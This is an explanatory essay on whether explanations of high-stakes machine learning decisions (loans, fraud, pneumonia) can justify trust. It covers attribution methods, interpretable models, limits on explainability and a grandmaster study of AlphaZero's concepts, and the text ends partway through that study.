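# Can explanations justify trust in high-stakes machine learning decisions? The arguments, and how explanations are tested with domain experts

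## High-stakes model decisions and the kinds of explanation offered for them

In machine learning, an algorithm uses past records to work out a rule, called a model, for predicting an outcome. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use models to estimate how likely a person is to miss a loan repayment or die from pneumonia, for example, and staff then act on the estimate. Many models combine their inputs through so many steps that nobody can follow how a person's records led to the estimate. Researchers and vendors therefore attach explanations to the output, and the research field that designs them is called explainable AI. A common argument for explanations is that they give the people who act on a model a reason to trust it. Whether they do depends a good deal on the kind of explanation and on what its reader has to decide.

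### Three decisions

A woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank's software collects her income, debts, savings and time in her current job, and a model estimates a 35% risk that she will default. The bank sends every application with a risk above 25% to a loan officer, who can refuse it, approve it or offer a smaller loan.

A cardholder buys a laptop at three in the morning from a shop she has never used. A model scores the payment for fraud risk using the amount, the hour, the shop and the card's history. The score is high, so the bank holds the payment until a fraud analyst releases or blocks it.

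A 70-year-old man arrives at a hospital with pneumonia. A model uses his age, blood pressure, test results and other illnesses to estimate his risk of dying. A doctor decides whether to admit him or send him home with antibiotics.

Mistakes in either direction do serious harm here, mostly to someone other than the person who made the decision. Some also stay hidden. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan, for example, the applicant never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid it. By contrast, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, give mail sorting and film recommendations as tasks where nobody needs to understand the model, because the problem is familiar and errors matter little. They follow the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim in saying that the need for explanation arises when designers cannot fully specify a problem. In one of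 their examples, a set of clinical records, only surgery confirms a diagnosis. Patients who had no operation have no confirmed diagnosis, so high accuracy on those records doesn't show how well the model works for them.

### How a feature attribution works

A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit or blame for one output. For the loan applicant it might look like this:

| Contribution | Change, in percentage points | Running total |
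|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk across applicants | | 20% |
| Debts | +12 | 32% |
| Short employment | +6 | 38% |
| Savings | −3 | 35% |

Two methods for computing such figures are especially well known. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the real case counting most. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change it makes to the prediction. SHAP's contributions always add up to the gap between the average prediction and this one, as they do in the table, but LIME's may not.

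The order matters because inputs interact. Suppose heavy debts raise the model's predicted risk more when the applicant is known to have a new job. Debts add 10 points if they are included before employment and 14 if they are included after it. Employment adds 8 points if it is included after debts and 4 if it is included before them. Savings subtract 3 points in any order. Averaging over the orders gives 12 points for debts and 6 for employment.

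With the applicant's short employment already in the calculation, replacing her debts with typical ones lowers her score by 14 points, to 21%. A loan officer could easily misread that 12 as meaning that her score would be 23%. Clearing her debts altogether would give some other figure, which the table does not include.

### Other kinds of explanation

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture to mark the regions that most affected the output. On a chest X-ray, it shows the doctor where to look but not what the model detected there, which could be a shadow on the lung or a label that the technician left in the frame.

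A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different result. If the applicant's debts had been €3,000 lower, for example, her predicted risk would have been 24% and her application would have passed without review. She can act on this. But there are usually many such changes (a longer time in her job might have had the same effect), and whoever designs the system chooses which ones she sees.

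Some explanations show similar past cases. The loan officer sees five earlier applicants with records close to this applicant's, two of whom defaulted, and can judge how well they match. The value of the comparison depends heavily on how the software measures similarity, since two applicants who look alike to a loan officer may be far apart in the model's calculations.

A written rationale is a short passage of prose giving reasons for a model's output. A large language model can write one for its own answer or for another model's score. This is probably the easiest kind of explanation to read, and it resembles what a colleague would offer. However, a language model can write a sensible paragraph about a loan file without access to the calculation that produced the score.

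Cited sources help a reader judge whether an answer is right, but they may reveal very little about how the system reached it. For example, a system that recommends a drug may attach a passage from the treatment guideline to support the recommendation. The doctor can then check the recommendation against the guideline without knowing anything about the model.

### Models that people can read directly

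Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate method is used to explain the output after the model has been trained. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read directly. Marcinkevičs and Vogt take this distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for interpretable models in high-stakes work. Many researchers, however, treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms.

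A falling rule list, which Rudin developed with Fulton Wang, is among the most readable kinds of model. It is a series of if-then rules applied in order, with the predicted risk dropping at each step. A lender's list might put the risk at 60% if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, otherwise at 35% if debts exceed half of income, and otherwise at 8%. Wang and Rudin built one for judging whether a mass on a mammogram is malignant.

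An algorithm can also produce scoring tables, which doctors have long used on paper. Berk Ustun and Rudin's method considers only tables with whole-number points and searches for the one that gets the fewest training cases wrong, with a penalty for each input used. The search took under ten minutes on a dataset of 1,922 cases.

Generalised additive models allow more flexibility. They have the form

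g(prediction) = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ),

where each x is one input, each s is a curve that the algorithm fits to the data, and g is a fixed function that converts the prediction to a scale on which contributions can be added. A reader can plot the curves one by one and see how predicted risk changes with age, say, or blood pressure. Rich Caruana and colleagues added terms for pairs of inputs and applied the result to pneumonia patients. Their model had picked up a pattern in which patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real in the records, because hospitals treated such patients more aggressively, but a doctor who took it as a reason to send an asthmatic home would have put the patient in danger. Since the term was there to be read, the researchers could find it and take it out.

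A model with a simple form can still be hard to follow. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton points out that a weighted sum of thousands of inputs is no easier to understand than a small neural network. For tabular data, the evidence is weak that interpretable models are much less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. Caruana's additive model performed about as well on the pneumonia records as methods nobody could interpret. Interpretable models don't help much with X-rays or free text, where a short list of rules about pixels or words would mean little.

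### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

In another version of the loan example, the bank's model barely uses the applicant's debts, and nearly all of the 15 points above the average come from her postcode. But the explanation on the loan officer's screen lists high debts and short employment as the reasons. Any loan officer would find that convincing, since debts and unstable work are standard grounds for caution. If the bank reran the model with her debts set to zero, the score would hardly change. The applicant may spend two years paying off her debts and get the same refusal, and the loan officer has no hint that the model may be penalising people from her neighbourhood.

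Such a mismatch can arise without bad intent. Debt levels vary by postcode, so an attribution method can credit postcode with the effect of debt, or the reverse. A language model that writes its rationale from the application file alone tends to produce the reasons that loan officers usually give.

The asthma finding is the reverse case, an explanation that accurately described the model but looked absurd to anyone with medical training. The absurdity was useful because it exposed a fault, which would have stayed in the model if the researchers had changed the explanation to make it more plausible.

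Faithfulness was also at issue in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that a US defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite this work as an example of explanation exposing possible bias, but add that the analysis might be flawed. Rudin objects that the journalists' model was too simple. If COMPAS treats age in a more complicated way than their model allowed, an effect of age could have appeared as an effect of race. The COMPAS formula is proprietary, so outsiders could not settle the dispute by reading it.

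### Who the explanation is for

A domain expert, such as a doctor, fraud analyst or loan officer, is trained in the field where the decision is made, not in building models. The expert must decide, often within minutes, whether to follow the model on a single case. An ML practitioner builds, tests or maintains models and looks for faults that recur across thousands of cases. Engineers at Uber built a visual tool called Manifold for this kind of debugging. The affected person is the applicant, cardholder or patient, who may want to correct an error, contest the outcome or do better next time.

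One explanation seldom serves everyone involved. The attribution table could show an ML practitioner that the model relies too heavily on employment, while the applicant would find the counterfactual about her debts more useful. The loan officer may need a sign that this applicant is unlike the people whose records were used to build the model, which neither explanation provides.

### Legal duties to explain

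Some of the demand for explanations comes from laws that mainly protect the people affected by decisions. In the United States, the CFPB (the federal consumer finance regulator) publishes the official text of Regulation B, which governs what lenders must tell applicants they turn down. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the notice must either give specific reasons or tell applicants they can request them within 60 days. A low score alone is not a sufficient reason. The CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on applying this duty to complex algorithms in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, but this did not repeal the regulation. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions based solely on automated processing. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper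 from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An algorithm had rated a woman too unreliable for a phone contract, and the company resisted disclosure partly by citing trade secrecy. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind her result.

The EU's AI Act goes further, because it also covers decisions that a person makes using a model's output. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out affected people's right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes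 credit scoring but excepts fraud detection, as the trade body Leaseurope notes, so the right covers the loan applicant but probably not the card holder. It also doesn't cover a hospital model that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept that date but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. It also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly, and sets a separate 2030 deadline for those meant for public authorities. Many loan applicants will therefore probably have no usable Article 86 right for some time.

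## Whether an accurate explanation can be short enough to understand

Laws that grant a right to an explanation assume that somebody can supply one that is both accurate and intelligible. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can do this for some decisions. He mostly has in mind AI far more capable than people, but his main example is a mortgage application.

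A neural network takes 100 facts about an applicant and approves or refuses the loan. A printout of all 100 facts and every weight in the network would be accurate but of no use to the applicant. The bank could instead name the two facts that counted most. She could follow that easily, but the other 98 facts also contributed, and the top two on their own might have led to a different decision.

The argument has four premises:

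1. The decision rests on a very large number of factors.
2. A person can follow only a few of them.
3. An explanation that leaves any of them out is inaccurate.
4. For some models, no shorter description reproduces everything the model does.

Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". His argument assumes that an explanation containing, for example, 100 facts cannot always be made short enough to read without losing information. He supports this premise with a standard result about data compression. No method can shorten every string of bits without losing information, because there are more long strings than short ones. He also considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain, but rejects the idea because such a system would sometimes pass over the best decision.

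Finding out how many factors a person can follow requires experiments, and experts may be able to follow more than novices. Mathematics and philosophy are more useful for assessing the other three premises.

### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys described a similar problem in computer simulations, which he called epistemic opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites his 2004 account, in which a simulation is opaque if nobody can directly inspect and verify most of its steps. Each step may be simple arithmetic, but there are too many for anyone to check.

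*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) discusses a stricter definition that Humphreys gave in 2011. A process is essentially opaque to a person at a given time if that person, by nature, cannot know all of the elements that bear on what the process lets us know. The word "all" makes this condition easy to meet, since a process would still be opaque to someone who knew 95% of those elements but could not know the rest.

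Humphreys later wrote of "representational opacity" in neural networks, an obstacle to understanding that is separate from an explanation's length. In Ratti's example, a psychiatrist who chooses cortical thickness as an input to a model knows what the number means, but a network that constructs its own inputs from a brain scan may rely on quantities that nobody has a name for. An explanation in terms of those quantities could be short and still mean nothing to its reader.

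### Rao's theorems

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives the argument a mathematical form. A model f is a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation g is another function that approximates it. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity: K(g) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that computes g. An explanation counts as interpretable if K(g) is at most k, where k stands for how much a person can take in. The error function is then

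ε(k) = the smallest error between f and any g with K(g) ≤ k.

"Error" can mean the average disagreement over the inputs that come up in practice, or the largest disagreement on any input at all.

There are at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs of up to k bits, so they can describe at most that many functions. Suppose a lender's model uses only five yes/no features, such as whether the applicant rents. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible applicants, and the model accepts or refuses each, so there are 2³² possible models, or about 4.3 billion. Programs of up to 20 bits can describe at most 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 of them, about 0.05%. For every other model, any explanation that short gives the wrong answer for at least one of the 32 applicants.

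Rao's central result, the complexity gap theorem, applies to every model. If an explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two must disagree on at least one input. To prove this, suppose that such an explanation g agrees with the model f on every input. Then they are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f, which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

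Rao concludes from this that regulators face a trilemma. They must limit AI capabilities by restricting how complex models can be, accept more than negligible error in explanations, or give up on explanations that people can understand. Without a limit on complexity, some models will be too complex for a person to understand, and any explanation of them that a person can understand will be wrong somewhere. Rao considers a rule that demands "full explainability" without stating how much error is acceptable to be a contradiction.

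### How much the theorems prove

The gap theorem is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the definitions. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that does exactly what f does, so no shorter program does exactly that. The theorem also doesn't show how often the explanation goes wrong. If an explanation of a yes/no model gives the wrong answer for one applicant in a million, its largest error is as bad as possible, but its average error is tiny. Rao's trilemma depends on the largest error, so it rules out perfect explanations but still allows ones that almost never fail. Few regulators would reject these. The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act, for example, covers the main elements of a single decision, which is much less than a full reproduction of the model.

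Rao has a stronger result for random functions. If a coin flip fixes the answer to each input, any explanation much shorter than the full list of answers will almost certainly get at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. (Rao states this for explanations nearly as long as the list, but the proof works only up to about 18% of its length.) But a lender trains a model because past defaults, unlike coin flips, follow patterns, and patterns make short descriptions possible.

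Many lenders' models add up weighted points and refuse anyone above a cut-off. In the five-feature example, only 94,572 of the 4.3 billion possible functions have that form, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. An accurate explanation can also be shorter when the inputs are related, as with income, rent and savings, which tend to rise together. Rao shows that if data with 1,000 inputs lie close to a surface of 10 dimensions, the length of an accurate explanation grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000.

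None of this proves that a person could read a compressed version of any particular network. A network compressed from a billion weights to a million would still be far too long to serve as an explanation. Compressing a model shows that it is compressible, but no general method can show that a model is incompressible, because K is uncomputable. Yampolskiy's premise about compression is therefore plausible for very large models, but his counting argument doesn't establish it for any of them.

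Another problem is that Rao equates program length (K) with the mental resources that understanding requires. The two can differ widely. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant whenever the digit of pi at the position given by her account number is odd. A few lines of code can compute this, but no loan officer could predict a refusal without running them. A bus timetable takes far more bits to encode, yet a child can use it. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo and a co-author as saying that Kolmogorov complexity measures information, "not the complexity to understand them". In *Position Paper*, a proposal for machine learning that produces readable source code, Juliano (2019) similarly says that clear code is often longer than it needs to be.

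### Explaining one decision

An applicant usually wants to know why she was refused, not how the model treats everybody. Rao proves that an explanation of a given length can be at least as accurate near one applicant as across all of them. Rao also makes the much stronger claim that explanations of a model's behaviour near one input can be extremely short, and uses it to justify methods such as LIME and SHAP. The proof of this claim holds only for neighbourhoods so small that the score barely changes inside them. In such a neighbourhood, "people almost identical to you score about 35%" is short and accurate, but it doesn't tell the applicant why she was refused.

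A more useful approach is to look for facts that settle the decision whatever the rest of the file contains. Suppose the mortgage model starts every applicant at 20 points and refuses anyone who reaches 50. An unpaid court debt adds 45 points, a missed payment this year adds 20, and the other 98 facts can together subtract at most 30. An applicant with both problems scores at least 55. The bank can tell her that these two facts were enough for a refusal. That explanation is completely accurate even though it leaves out the other 98 facts, because they affected her score but could not have changed the outcome.

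An explanation can therefore leave factors out and still be accurate, as long as its claim is modest enough. This won't always work. An applicant just over the cut-off may be refused because of dozens of small items, and listing them all would be as unhelpful as Yampolskiy expects. An extreme case is a model that refuses whenever an odd number of 100 yes/no answers are "yes". One sentence describes the whole model, but every decision depends on all 100 answers, because changing any one of them reverses the result. A short description of a model therefore doesn't guarantee short explanations of its decisions, and the mortgage model may be hard to describe even though some of its decisions are easy to explain.

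People may need software to find the decisive facts even in a model they can read. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and the obvious explanation of a result is the list of answers that led to it. *No silver bullet* (2023) points out that this list can contain any number of irrelevant answers. Suppose the first question is whether the applicant rents, but a missed payment leads to refusal on either branch. The explanation for refusing a renter with a missed payment would then include renting, although it made no difference. An algorithm can quickly find a correct set of reasons with nothing superfluous for decision trees and rule lists, but the same search is much harder for large neural networks.

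### Simplified explanations

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), the philosopher Andrés Páez questions whether understanding requires full accuracy. His first example is a subway map, which distorts distances and the positions of the tunnels so that passengers can read it easily, but must still show the right lines, stations and intersections. Similarly, an engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly false. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase for such models, "true enough", meaning that they depart from the truth only in ways that don't matter for their purpose.

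This is a good reply to anyone who demands 100% accuracy. Doctors and engineers rarely have a completely accurate account of anything, yet we don't conclude that they understand nothing. But a passenger with a bad map soon discovers the error by ending up at the wrong station, while a loan officer who reads that debts caused a high score, when the applicant's postcode did, may never discover it. Páez therefore asks that a simplified model be as faithful as possible to the original and that its limitations be fully disclosed. We can only know whether it meets those conditions by testing it against the original.

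Páez also sees a limit to explaining decisions one at a time. Someone who has merely heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth knows the cause but doesn't understand the warming, because she can't say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures. Similarly, the applicant with the court debt knows which two facts were enough for her refusal, but she can't tell whether paying off the debt would get her the loan, since that depends on the other 98 facts. Páez argues that a person needs some grasp of the model as a whole to answer such questions. How much this matters depends on the task. An applicant who only wants to check her file for mistakes can manage without it, but a loan officer who has to judge how far a fact missing from the file should change the score probably can't.

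### Using a simple model from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accepts that post hoc explanations cannot be perfectly accurate. Her reasoning resembles the gap theorem. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. But she concludes that people should build interpretable models in the first place. An explanation method that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which one.

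Rudin's opponents reply that interpretable models are less accurate. She denies that there is any necessary trade-off, particularly when the data are a table of meaningful inputs such as age or income. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows a smooth trade-off but is not based on data and has no units on its axes. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with data that ranged from repair tickets to cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were sparse, with few inputs.

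Another of her examples concerns COMPAS, the commercial score for predicting reoffending. An algorithm called CORELS looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ set at 0.01, for example, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. The rules' error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. With that many factors to enter, if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

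This comparison is only limited evidence against complicated machine learning. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. Three rules that match COMPAS might still predict less accurately than a good neural network. Rudin cites better evidence from other work, in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

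One reason a simple model can do so well is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 past borrowers and it gets 80% of them right. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the bank can't be confident that this model is better than one that scored 79%. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple, though all the good models for a problem might be complicated.

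The same effect complicates post hoc explanations. Yampolskiy quotes a survey by Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada, who observe that explanations can differ in detail between equally accurate models. The reasons a bank gives for refusing an applicant may then depend on which model it happened to choose.

### Recent comparisons of accuracy

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Its own benchmark is much broader, with 16 interpretable methods and 216 tabular datasets, but it includes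 no black-box model such as a deep neural network, so it cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. On yes/no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no interpretable method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't reveal which would do best, so a bank has to try several. Methods that search for sparse models also took significantly longer to train, although Rudin would say that computing time matters little compared with a flawed model in a high-stakes setting.

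Other results are less favourable to her. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that on tabular data, additive models remain competitive with neural networks, especially when datasets are small, but gradient-boosted trees generally outperform deep networks. A boosted model adds the outputs of many small trees, often hundreds, and is very hard to read as a whole. So a scoring table that matches a neural network may still be less accurate than the best available model. In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be interpretable beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets and matched, or came slightly behind, XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Researchers tend to get good results from methods they invented, but the standard interpretable models do seem to have been somewhat less accurate.

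*Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as contentious, and notes that researchers lack an objective measure of interpretability. On tabular data, the loss of accuracy appears to be small in many cases and zero in some, so it makes sense to build the interpretable model first and then ask what a complicated one would add. Rudin suggests two policies along these lines. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker policy looks easier to enforce, since regulators wouldn't have to decide what counts as equal performance.

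### Images, text and large language models

Rudin's case is much less convincing for data that doesn't come in tables. She acknowledges that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (2021) objects that interpretable models cannot adequately handle many real problems. It cites David Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average results for patients, even if it is opaque.

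Accurate explanations are harder to keep short when the inputs are images or text. Each column in a loan table means something by itself, but a single pixel doesn't, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. For example, "pneumonia, no fever" and "fever, no pneumonia" contain the same words but mean different things. A hospital can partly solve this by having a neural network convert an X-ray into a few named findings, which a scoring table then adds up. The doctor can see how the findings produced the score, but not how the network decided that there was a shadow on the lung.

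Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody has written a list of rules that does a comparable job. Yampolskiy's premises about the number of factors and the lack of a short description are most plausible for these models. A doctor who asks one for a drug recommendation can at best hope for an accurate but partial explanation of that one answer, and cannot tell whether the explanation is accurate just by reading it.

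## Whether experts can follow reasoning that is new to them

Yampolskiy argues that no human could completely understand an exact explanation of some decisions made by very capable AI. He calls this "incomprehensibility". A doctor, for example, might be given a complete and exact explanation of a drug recommendation and still be unable to follow all of it. This problem is separate from Yampolskiy's argument about compression, which concerned whether an accurate explanation can be made short.

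Yampolskiy's ideal explanation is a proof that the decision is correct. For example, a chess program that sacrifices its queen could show that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. This would establish that the sacrifice is good, although the proof might not resemble the calculation the program used to choose it. A reader may not understand such a proof because it is too long, uses unfamiliar concepts or is beyond human ability, and these obstacles have different remedies.

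### Length, unfamiliar concepts and limited ability

If the opponent has three possible replies at each of the 11 turns before checkmate, the proof contains 3¹¹ = 177,147 lines of play. A club player could follow any one of them on a board, but nobody would read them all. A short program can check them in seconds, so the player can be sure that the sacrifice works without having much idea why. Software can therefore help when a proof is too long to read, at least for someone who only needs to know that the answer is right.

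Unfamiliar concepts can make even a short explanation useless. If someone had told a surgeon in 1840 to wash his hands because bacteria cause fever, he would have understood the instruction but not the reason. He would have needed teaching that the medical profession took decades to provide.

Limited ability would be the most serious obstacle, because software and teaching might not overcome it. Yampolskiy predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high, and he suspects that the real limit is lower. He also cites average quantitative scores on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, which are 163 for students who plan to study mathematical sciences and 148 for those who plan to study history.

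This is weak evidence. IQ ranks people against each other, and a score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the average. Nobody knows how to assign such a number to a concept. The GRE averages partly reflect what students have studied. People also use paper and software to extend their memories, and divide hard problems among themselves. There may well be ideas that no human could grasp, but there is little reason to think that a model that predicts loan defaults or deaths from pneumonia contains one. For a loan officer with ten minutes per file, the length of an explanation and its unfamiliar concepts are much more likely to be the problem.

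### Ghani's dilemma

An expert may follow an explanation and still be unable to tell whether it is right. In *AI Makes Decisions We Don't Understand. That's a Problem*, Xu (2021) reports that Rayid Ghani, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the uses of AI into tasks that people do well but slowly, such as labelling photographs, and tasks that they do badly, such as predicting who will be unemployed for a long time. People can easily spot a mistake in the first kind, such as a cat labelled "dog". They have more need of an explanation for the second kind but lack the knowledge to judge it, and Ghani points out that they wouldn't need the computer if they had that knowledge.

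A fraud analyst might face both sides of the dilemma. The model gives one payment a high score because a tiny purchase at a petrol station came just before a large one at an electronics shop. She knows that thieves test stolen cards this way, so she finds the explanation convincing, but she would probably have blocked the payment anyway. The model gives another payment a high score because of the exact interval between two purchases and the last two digits of the amount. This could be a sign of criminal software that no analyst has noticed yet, or an accident of the training data, and she can't tell which from what she knows. If she accepts only explanations she recognises, she will ignore the model in the cases where it has the most to add.

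Ghani nevertheless thinks explanations are useful as a sanity check. In his example, an explanation reveals that a medical model relies heavily on the day of the week patients were admitted. People would then suspect the model, or the hospital would investigate its own care. The explanation doesn't settle which is at fault, but staff can compare rotas and death rates to find out. An expert can sometimes judge a new pattern by knowing what might have caused it. Even a doctor who had never noticed the asthma pattern before seeing it in the pneumonia model could explain it by knowing how hospitals treat asthmatics.

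The dilemma also has little force when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A model that finds a dangerous interaction among a patient's 14 prescriptions saves the doctor a long search, and she can confirm the interaction in a reference book. Similarly, the fraud analyst can check a suspicious transaction by phoning the cardholder.

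A loan officer can't do the same with a 35% risk of default. The applicant may take years to repay or default, and even then a single outcome won't show whether 35% was the right figure. She can check some of the explanation, since the file shows whether the applicant has the debts and she knows that debts raise risk. But she can't tell whether the debts should add 12 percentage points or 6, and the bank bought the model because it is supposed to weigh such things better than she does.

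### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experts could escape the dilemma if they could learn what the model has learned. Chess is a convenient test because programs play far better than any human and players can study the consequences of a move on the board. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Even so, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the internal activity of its neural network, so much of what it had learned was familiar.

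In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible lines of play. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers defined a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

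To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search ranked highest with a weaker line from the same search. They looked for the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their absolute values, such that

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the better and weaker lines. (The aim is a strictly higher score on the better line, since weights of zero would satisfy the condition trivially.) For concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

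Suppose a layer has only three activations, (2, 0, 5) after the better move and (2, 4, 1) after the weaker one. The weights (0, 0, 1) give the moves scores of 5 and 1, and the weights (0, −1, 0) give them 0 and −4, so both sets of weights score the better move higher. The researchers narrowed down the possible weights by adding other weaker lines, which branched off at different points.

To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers used positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. They then filtered out candidate concepts that could not be taught. For each concept, they found an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained this "student" on some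 of those positions and tested it on others. Students learned significantly more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The other filter was for novelty. The researchers collected the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and tried to reconstruct each concept from each collection. They kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games, which removed another 27.1%. This measures novelty indirectly, since grandmasters may know an idea that rarely appears in their games. Fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

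The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. In phase 1, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. In phase 2, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines of play. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random, and never named or described the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

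| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues report a change of 6 percentage points for the fourth player, which would be correct if phase 3 had also contained 16 puzzles. Together, the players improved from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

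In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked an enemy pawn to advance, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left the enemy king slightly exposed, which made it possible several moves later to sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination was new. The grandmaster's score on the concept behind this puzzle rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

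### How far the chess result goes

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. They report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose for 8 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, and gains come in whole puzzles, so the standard error across the 13 concepts should be at least 0.3. The average would still be more than two standard errors above zero, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain, and almost half of it came from one player.

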